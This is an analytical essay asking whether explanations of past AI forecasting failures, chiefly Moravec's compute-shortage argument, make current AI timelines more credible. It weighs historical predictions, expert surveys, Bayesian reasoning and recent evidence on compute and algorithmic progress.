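# Does a good explanation of past forecasting failures make today's AI forecasts more credible?

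## What is the argument, and which failures is it meant to explain?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. Researchers have published such forecasts since the 1950s, most often about human-level AI, meaning a machine with roughly the general intelligence of an ordinary adult. Several of the best-known early forecasts named dates in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and those dates passed without such a machine. A forecast is a miss if its stated outcome did not happen by the stated time, or happened much earlier.

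People who publish AI timelines are often told that AI forecasts have always failed. A common reply is that we know why they failed, and that the cause has since gone away. The debate is pressing because timelines have been changing quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism about short timelines in 2025, followed by a shift in early 2026, when many experts came to expect an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems) very soon. Given the earlier failures, it is fair to ask those experts why their forecasts should be more credible.

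### The reply in premises

The reply has four steps:

1. Earlier forecasts of advanced AI missed.
2. Some cause, C, explains why they missed.
3. C no longer holds.
4. So today's forecasts escape the old record.

An explained miss is a failed forecast for which the forecaster, or a successor, has offered a cause, whether or not that cause is the real one.

An early explicit case is a 2003 post on the blog Abstract Factory about the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated when computer hardware would match the human brain. The blogger's first "standard objection" is that AI researchers have been promising imminent breakthroughs for fifty years, but he calls Moravec's analysis "immune" to it. Moravec attributed the earlier failures to a shortage of computing power. He argued that shrinking budgets had kept the power available to AI researchers nearly constant for decades, and that this had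 only recently changed. More power would change the kinds of programs people wrote as well as how fast they ran.

"Immune" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The same blogger did not fully accept Moravec's analysis, since an objection to a forecast can fail while the forecast remains doubtful for other reasons. Step 4 could mean only that the old misses give no reason to doubt today's forecasts, or, more strongly, that today's forecasts deserve more trust than they would if nobody had ever forecast AI before. The premises support at most the weaker reading, and only if C caused most of the old misses and no new cause of failure has replaced it. People rarely state these two assumptions.

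### Four kinds of cause

Moravec's explanation, a shortage of computing power, is an example of a missing input. It implies that the method, meaning the model or reasoning that turns assumptions into a forecast, was sound, but that the forecaster expected more computing power than was available. An advantage of this kind of explanation is that anyone can measure how much computing power exists now and check whether the shortage is over.

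Others blame the technical approach. Most of the leading early AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to hand-coded rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that approach in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, expected to find the report weak but came to think Dreyfus was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. The historian Thomas Haigh also faults the approach in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He notes that computer scientists of the same era were also over-optimistic about graphics and databases, but their successors eventually surpassed those predictions. Since all these fields were hyped, something particular to AI must explain the difference, but that could as easily be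 the difficulty of the goal as the approach.

Blaming past failures on the approach researchers used makes premise 3 hard to check. Researchers have changed their approach since the 1960s, and today's leading systems learn from data. But the old approach also looked promising to the people using it, and few of them saw its limits before they reached them.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, preferred to think he had the right outcome and the wrong date. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's machine beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reports that Simon said in a 1994 interview that his chess forecast was off by only a factor of four. Four times ten years from 1957 is 1997, which is strikingly accurate if Simon did say this three years before the match. Gobet's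 obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, records that the result pleased Simon but also disappointed him, because the machine won essentially by brute-force calculation, while his own research was about selective search guided by rules of thumb. Simon was therefore wrong about the method as well as the date, and he could not credit his theory of thinking with the outcome.

A forecast built on explicit arithmetic may fail because one number was badly estimated. A retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a well-known 2020 timeline makes this point in a subtitle, "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." The repair is easy, since the forecaster changes the number and keeps the method. It is also tempting, because a forecaster whose model has a dozen parameters can blame any one of them.

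### What the early forecasters said

All of these explanations assume premise 1, which is less certain than it looks. Muehlhauser found many of the published predictions and read them in context. He concluded that AI hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate what some of the famous predictions implied.

Simon's 1957 list, made with his collaborator Allen Newell, is authentic. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints it. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess forecast had plainly missed by 1967. In the same talk, Simon said that machines would come to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". That remark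 sounds just as bold, but it has no date, so it can't be proved wrong by any particular year.

Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" is a harder case. Muehlhauser notes that Simon went on to list the jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, and doubts that he was forecasting human-level AI at all. This is only half convincing, because comparative advantage is relative, and people could keep jobs even if machines did every job better. In Simon's own example, which Langlois quotes, computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling grievances, so the executives handle the grievances. Elsewhere in the essay, Simon expected machines that could technically replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than twenty-five years",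 and said it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within ten years. Those dated technical forecasts were wrong. Langlois thinks Simon's economic account of which work people would go on doing has held up.

The mathematician I. J. Good made several forecasts between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that it came within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an intelligence explosion. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" more probable than not before the century ended. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he gave in 1962.

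Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961, at age 33, that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. He died in 2016. This barely counts as a failed forecast, because he said only "may". His forecast did fail in 1967, when he claimed that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

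Minsky may never have made one of the forecasts attributed to him. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined the robot travelling about the moon for months, though one historian says it could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser does not fully clear Minsky. Minsky later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that success might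 take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981.

*Marvin Minsky*, an entry in the anonymous online archive Boys Who Cried AI, nonetheless lists the quotation as a closed case with a predicted arrival of 1978, and attributes the miss to the symbolic programme not scaling as expected. That may be true of symbolic AI, but it doesn't work as an explanation of this miss, because there may have been no forecast to miss. An explanation can sound just as plausible when the failure never happened as described.

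### The forecasters nobody quotes

Simon, Good and Minsky were only part of the field. The earliest known survey of expert timelines, from 1972, covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence in 20 years or less, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (the figures total 101% because of rounding). AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, named after the researcher who published the poll, describes the same answers slightly differently, as choices of 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years, with almost nobody expecting success in under 20.

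On that reading the median answer was fifty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost all later surveys had shorter medians, which ran at thirty to forty years when she wrote. The answer options were coarse, so some who chose fifty may have meant thirty-five. Still, these were hardly enthusiasts. Firschein (1973) and his coauthors, who printed the survey table, described machines as "still remote" from human-like intelligence. The 27% had missed by 1992. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022, which is a bad result for the middle group on any ordinary reading of "adult human level". But the 42% who said longer have not missed, so the claim that AI forecasts have always failed is false of the largest group in the oldest survey.

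The usual impression comes from public statements, and people who make them differ from people who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that all six published predictions it examined from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If early and late predictions came from the same distribution, that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Muehlhauser suggests that one reason is that early researchers who doubted rapid progress had less motive to write about it.

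The field also did not promise human-level AI every year. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two from Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated trends in computer power. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the real "AI winter", the long slump in faith and funding, from the collapse of that boom. He rejects the earlier winter that popular histories place in the 1970s, noting that membership of the main American special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. There was therefore little or no collapse in general AI forecasts in 1985, or decline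 in the field's size in 1975, for an author to explain.

The collection is narrow. About 70% of its 65 forecasts come from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked for an institute whose co-founder belonged to the futurist circle, and Muehlhauser thinks a search through other networks might have found quite different forecasts.

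Critics of AI forecasting have relied heavily on this sort of data. Armstrong and Sotala, using a database of 95 timeline predictions, found that experts contradicted one another, that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that both looked just like earlier predictions that had failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. This is the strongest form of the objection because the resemblance between old and new forecasts has been measured.

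AI Impacts found a flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that every year people split their forecasts evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. After three decades, most of the ten-year forecasts have expired and most of the thirty-year ones have not, so the failed forecasts are mainly short ones even though nobody's habits have changed. If the failed forecasts still resemble the whole collection, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones, which would count in the newer ones' favor. But AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly and found them very similar, which it counts somewhat against the newer methods. The underlying data stop well before the 2020s, so they can't show whether forecasts from the 2020s resemble earlier ones.

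The sceptics of the 1960s are a further difficulty for premise 2. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and in 1963 he judged that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". He also wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, one for every neuron in the brain by his count, nobody would know how to connect them. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, listened to the optimists at a 1961 panel and was not at all persuaded. Both men knew the same computers as Simon and Minsky. A shortage of computing power may explain why human-level AI did not arrive by 1980, but it cannot by itself explain why Simon expected it and Shannon did not.

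Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than fifteen hours of study, mostly among optimists, he might have shared their enthusiasm, and that more than forty hours would probably have brought him close to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits he cannot test this without hindsight. If he is right, though, the forecasters failed partly because they misjudged evidence available at the time, a problem that faster hardware does not fix.

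### What a miss is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far a miss should lower confidence in a forecaster. In its odds form it takes a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

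Suppose a commuter thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that her new bus app is reliable. A reliable app gets an arrival badly wrong one time in ten, and an unreliable one does so half the time. On the first morning, the bus does not come. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or one fifth, so her odds drop to 3 to 5, a probability of about 38%. Then she finds that a burst water main, which no app could have foreseen, has closed the road. The bus would have failed to come whichever kind of app she had, so the likelihood ratio for the burst main and the missing bus together is 1, and her odds return to 3 to 1.

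They do not go higher, because that would require the app to get something right that a bad app would probably have got wrong. The same holds for AI forecasters. A perfect excuse can keep a miss from counting against them, which is the weak reading of step 4, but the strong reading requires successes. The commuter was also lucky to see the closed road herself. A message from the app's makers blaming the traffic would have been weaker evidence.

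The rule also requires an accurate description of the evidence. Minsky may not have made the forecast of three to eight years attributed to him, so anyone who counts it against AI forecasters may be applying a likelihood ratio to something that never happened.

### Conditional and dated forecasts

At the 1961 panel, Minsky said he doubted that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas given only a larger memory, but he still thought it possible. He was also willing to bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a human. Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

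Minsky's remark about memory is a conditional forecast, which states what follows if some input reaches a given level. Pierce was asking for a dated forecast, which must also predict when the input will reach that level. Good's 1962 writing contains both. He reasoned that if someone could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then someone could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. That reasoning doesn't depend on the date, but his date of 1978 also requires somebody to have built the lizard-level machine by then. This is an auxiliary assumption, a further claim that the method needs before it can yield a date.

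A dated forecast can therefore miss because the input arrives late, or because it arrives on time but doesn't have the predicted effect. Someone who explains a miss by a missing input gives up the date but keeps the claim that the input would have that effect. That can be honest, but the claim is still untested. Good's chain from lizard to Newton, for example, was no better supported in 1979 than in 1962.

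Moravec's forecast divides the same way. The conditional part is that about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) of computing power would be enough to match overall human behaviour. The date comes from assuming that hardware keeps improving exponentially. If it does, the Abstract Factory post argued, even a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would delay the result by only a few years, for example from fifty years to fifty-three. That argument covers errors in the amount of computing power needed, but not the possibility that machines reach 100 million MIPS and still cannot do what people do.

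## Did a shortage of computing power cause the early failures?

Moravec began to blame a shortage of compute (the amount of calculation available to run or train an AI system) in the 1970s, while he was a doctoral student at Stanford. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The computer took several minutes to process each picture, so checking whether a change had helped could take hours. He couldn't try some ideas at all, because they would have made the program another ten or a hundred times slower. Moravec (1978) concluded in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the machines AI researchers used were "a hundred thousand to a million times too slow" to match people at tasks such as seeing.

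Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, disagreed with him about computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were good enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory. McCarthy joked that supplying it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Both men were explaining the same lack of success, and what happened once computers improved gives some evidence about which of them was right.

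### How large was the gap?

Moravec reached his 1978 figure in two ways. First, he estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He divided this by about ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. For the second estimate, he used the number of neurons in the brain. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain's capacity is roughly a million times the PDP-10's.

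The largest scientific computers of 1978 cost about $10 million and ran at about 100 times the speed of a PDP-10. By Moravec's figures, they were still a thousand to ten thousand times too slow, so nobody sold a computer that was fast enough.

Twenty years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job:

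1. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. The retina makes about a million such detections per image, which would take a computer 100 million instructions.
3. It handles about ten images per second, so matching it takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching overall human behaviour takes about 100 million MIPS.

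The last step is the shakiest. Anders Sandberg criticised it in the published discussion of the paper, which opens with Hanson (1998), *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised piece of tissue, could stand in for the rest of the brain. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons instead of volume gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but it implies that the figure was too large. Sandberg also made a separate estimate of 10 billion MIPS, based on the signals that pass between groups of cortical neurons. Moravec's own estimates rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998.

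The estimates range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. Even if computers double in power every year, they need about thirteen years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest, so the range matters a lot for forecasting a date. It matters much less for explaining the early failures, because AI programs of the 1970s ran at about 1 MIPS, a millionth of the lowest estimate. All the estimates assume that a machine must do roughly as much calculation as a brain, or at least as an efficient imitation of one. McCarthy's position amounts to rejecting that assumption.

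### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

A gap of this size could explain why nobody had built a human-level machine by 1980. It doesn't explain why AI seemed to be making so little progress while computers in general were improving quickly. Moravec addressed this in the "False Start" section of his 1998 paper. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

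The main reason was that each generation of computers gave more power per dollar, but researchers spent correspondingly less on each computer. According to *Power and Presence*, a chapter of Moravec's book *Robot* (1998), AI researchers had access to $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s.

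Moravec was answering colleagues who thought human-level AI was centuries away because fifty years of work had barely produced the intelligence of an insect. He replied that progress had not been steady, because AI had "marked time" for thirty of those years. He was using the compute explanation to try to show that the slow past was a poor guide to the future, rather than to excuse Simon's forecasts.

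The freeze ended around 1990. By Moravec's count, AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Over the same years programs learned to read printed text and recognise speech, and robots drove long distances across country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

Text-reading programs illustrate his claim that more computing power changes the kinds of programs people write. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, these programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. If that pattern is general, compute and method are hard to separate as causes of the early failures, because researchers choose methods their machines can run.

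To estimate a date, Moravec added an economic assumption. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person, so human-like machines would not arrive until a computer costing about $1,000 was powerful enough. Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers were doubling in power every year in the late 1990s, which would have put the date near 2016. At the 1980s rate of one doubling every eighteen months, it would have been about 2024. Moravec said that home computers would be powerful enough before 2030.

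### Chess as a comparison case

Chess programs had access to more computing power than most AI programs. The game attracted publicity, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and other companies gave chess programmers time on their best machines. If a shortage of compute was holding AI back, chess should have advanced while the rest of the field stalled, and it did. Moravec's chart shows chess programs' ratings rising from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700, world-champion level, in 1997. In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as the ones that earlier chess programs had used.

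This is better evidence than the failure of early AI alone, because it compares two parts of the same field over the same decades. But they differed in more than computing power. Chess programmers also had special-purpose chips, libraries of openings and endings, and advice from grandmasters. Chess may also be better suited to fast computers. Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist who commented on Moravec's paper, thought chess needed only a fairly simple program structure, while Go and everyday thinking needed much more complicated ones.

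Moravec's own history describes two game-playing programs that IBM had in 1958, Alex Bernstein's for chess and Arthur Samuel's for checkers, both of which ran on an IBM 704. Bernstein's program played atrociously, while Samuel's, which learned how to score positions, went on to beat a Connecticut checkers champion. Checkers is an easier game, so this doesn't prove much about learning, but the computer clearly wasn't the only thing that determined how well a program played.

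Moravec also used chess to support his figure of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, but this argument is weak. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported the retina estimate. But he gave no independent reason for that efficiency. If a machine with a tenth of Deep Blue's power had won the match, an efficiency of one three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too.

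### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, an economist, wrote that Moravec's paper had made him consider becoming much more hopeful about AI. He then asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one that anyone in AI can use. If it depends on the typical computer, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the largest, Moravec needed to show that the largest machines had also stalled, but he had mostly described typical ones. Hanson thought AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

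In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical trying half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the computer on his desk. He said that AI researchers had never had enough money to buy and run a real supercomputer.

Moravec was less convincing about the firings. Giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would multiply each remaining site's computing power by a hundred, which he equated with about seven years of ordinary improvement. He objected that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, progress should still speed up, because a tenth of the money would be going to a hundredth of the people.

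Moravec then conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but he still thought that compute determined the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998. He also sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have enough power by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in the time. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, an equation for how much progress a given number of researchers makes with a given amount of compute. His reason was that if any number of people could usefully work at once, the best plan would be to stop all research until hardware became cheap enough and then hire millions of researchers.

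Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition had all improved as computers did. But many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend so heavily on computer speed. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how many facts a program had, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge someone would have to enter. If a sample consists of fields that people already regard as limited by computing power, progress in it will naturally follow computing power.

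Moravec replied that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only conscious thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He was therefore conceding that computing power alone was not enough. When Hanson asked whether faster computers would gather those terabytes, Moravec agreed that bigger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

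The reply also affects how far a shortage of computing power can excuse the early forecasts. If Simon and Newell were pursuing the wrong approach, a faster computer would not have made their forecasts come true. Moravec blamed the shortage in defense of his own method, and he faulted his predecessors both for having too little computing power and for failing to notice.

### One obstacle or the only obstacle?

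The compute explanation combines two claims that are easy to run together:

- Too little compute was enough to cause failure.
- Enough compute is enough for success.

A car with an empty fuel tank and a dead battery won't start. The empty tank is a complete explanation, since the car wouldn't start without fuel even with a new battery, but filling the tank still wouldn't start the car.

If Moravec's numbers were even roughly right, AI programs before 1990 ran on machines a million times too slow to match a human, and would have failed whether their designs were good or bad. We therefore can't tell from those failures whether good designs already existed and lacked only the hardware. Duch called speed "just one necessary condition" and the proper structure of intelligent machines another. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second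 its machines would perform but achieved little.

Moravec supported the second claim by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence by trial and error, through small steps that were each useful, and in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments by his estimate. He argued that engineers could do the same, and could sometimes look at how biology had solved a problem. He added that a mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, so size seemed to account for much of the difference in intelligence. In 1978 he had compared AI to flight, where people learned to refine their aeroplanes after they had engines strong enough to get a poor design off the ground.

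This makes it reasonable to expect that some path to human-level AI exists. But it is little help in predicting a date, which depends on how long researchers must search for that path once they have the hardware. Evolution took 10^18 experiments, and a research programme that needed anywhere near that many could take a very long time.

### What happened when the compute arrived

The best-known turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They used a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many numerical connections. Researchers had worked out the main training method by the 1980s. Unlike earlier researchers, the three had two graphics cards made for video games and more than a million labelled photographs, along with some improvements in design. This fits Moravec's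 account well, since an old idea began to work when people could afford the computing power to run it. The labelled photographs also fit Hanson's point about knowledge.

Large language models, which learn from text by predicting the next word, fit both men's views, though neither quite described them. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The researchers whom Hanson described were right that their programs needed a great deal of knowledge, but wrong to expect that people would have to enter it by hand. A program could extract that knowledge from text, given enough compute and a large enough collection of text.

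The data still matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of the published training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Their experiments were small, using at most 10^19 operations, and their tests were fairly easy. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements to algorithms help little or even hurt in small training runs, but help more as runs grow. The experiments may therefore understate what better models contribute at full size.

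The cleanest evidence that compute itself causes progress comes from models that differ in little besides compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. They measured or estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Models trained with more compute had longer time horizons, and the relationship was roughly steady over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope for all the models accounted for about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. They don't treat this as decisive, because they had only two families and the relationship levelled off somewhat at the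 top of the range.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. Moravec's general expectation that AI would start to progress much faster once computers did has held up.

### Did better methods matter more?

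Evidence also supports McCarthy's side. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets people get the same result with less compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarises an attempt to measure it, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. They combined scores from about 40 benchmarks to put about 200 models on a single scale of capability, then compared each frontier model's position on that scale with its training compute. They estimated that each year developers needed only about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

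Other estimates differ widely, though none is small. Whitfill and his coauthors put the rate at about 3.5 times per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes an older estimate of about 3 times per year for 2012 to 2023, and arrives at 16 to 60 times per year for 2023 to 2025. These two estimates differ partly because they count different things. The older one covers only the main stage of training, while the newer one tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least computing power, and includes improvements that developers make after the main stage.

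At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives some of the numbers behind his discussion. They compare pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training, with a general capability score for the finished model:

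| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three OpenAI models in the table were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but ranked third in capability. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but the table shows that a change of method can matter more than further progress with the old one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on the same kind of index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning.

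*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress. Even a share that large doesn't show that Moravec was wrong to blame the early failures on a shortage of computing power, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use compute.

Whitfill and his coauthors built this dependence into a model. They assume that a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how good the algorithms are. The horizon then grows according to

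growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithms)

where γ is the payoff from more effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, and that ideas may get harder to find. If β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra experimental compute helps, then in the long run

growth in algorithms = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

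If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, substituting the second equation into the first gives

growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

If λ/β is 1.5, algorithms supply 1.5 parts of every 2.5, or 60%, of progress. But in this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of algorithms, and therefore of the horizon. So algorithms can account for most of the progress even though all of it depends on compute. When Whitfill and his coauthors applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the projected arrival of systems that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moved from 2029 to 2033.

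The dependence on compute is something they assumed. They call the assumption contestable, and it leaves no room for AI researchers, human or artificial, to speed up algorithms by having better ideas. An appendix adds human labour to the equation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that includes both:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

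This is the kind of production function that Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998. We can use it to test Hanson's proposal with the budget in Moravec's reply, where 1,000 researchers cost $100 million a year and their computers cost another $100 million. Firing half the researchers and spending the savings on computers raises compute by half. Progress then falls to 0.5^0.55 × 1.5^0.45 ≈ 0.82 of its old rate. The exponents are a rough guess about a modern AI company, so we can't use them to determine what would have happened in 1998. But they show how Moravec could, without contradiction, believe that compute was badly needed and still refuse to fire anyone.

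Research labour can therefore be a bottleneck even when compute is plentiful. Tadepalli's example is Anthropic, where AI systems now do part of the research. The evaluation organisation METR attributed 80% of the company's recent research speed-up to AI. Tadepalli puts the figure at under half after counting the extra compute that the company would have had reason to buy to keep up with those systems. He says researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without the compute to test them, which is the same problem Moravec had with his camera program.

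None of these estimates covers the period that the compute explanation is about. They show what limits progress now, when developers have enormous computers and can choose between buying more and using them better. A researcher with a 1 MIPS computer in 1975 did not have that choice. Many of the recent improvements would also have been useless then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a huge advance over the design it replaced in 2017 and 2018, with an advantage that grows with scale. At the scale a PDP-10 could handle, that advantage would have been too small to notice.

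### Which parts of Moravec's account held up

Moravec was right that the early machines were far too slow for any approach that has since worked. A computer running at 1 MIPS would need about three trillion years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Even if better methods cut the number of operations by a factor of a million, it would still need three million years. McCarthy could be right in principle, since someone may yet find a method that a 1970s computer could have run. But nobody has come close in fifty years, so the evidence now favours Moravec.

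His 1998 hardware forecast was also impressive. The fastest graphics cards for home computers now perform about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second, which is the same number as 100 million MIPS. The match is loose, because these cards are specialised for doing many similar calculations at once and cost more than $1,000.

He also anticipated the general character of the software. He expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers grew more powerful. He described factories where computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's would process large sets of training examples and copy the results into many cheaper machines. Developers of language models now work similarly, training a model once at great expense and then running copies of it for millions of users.

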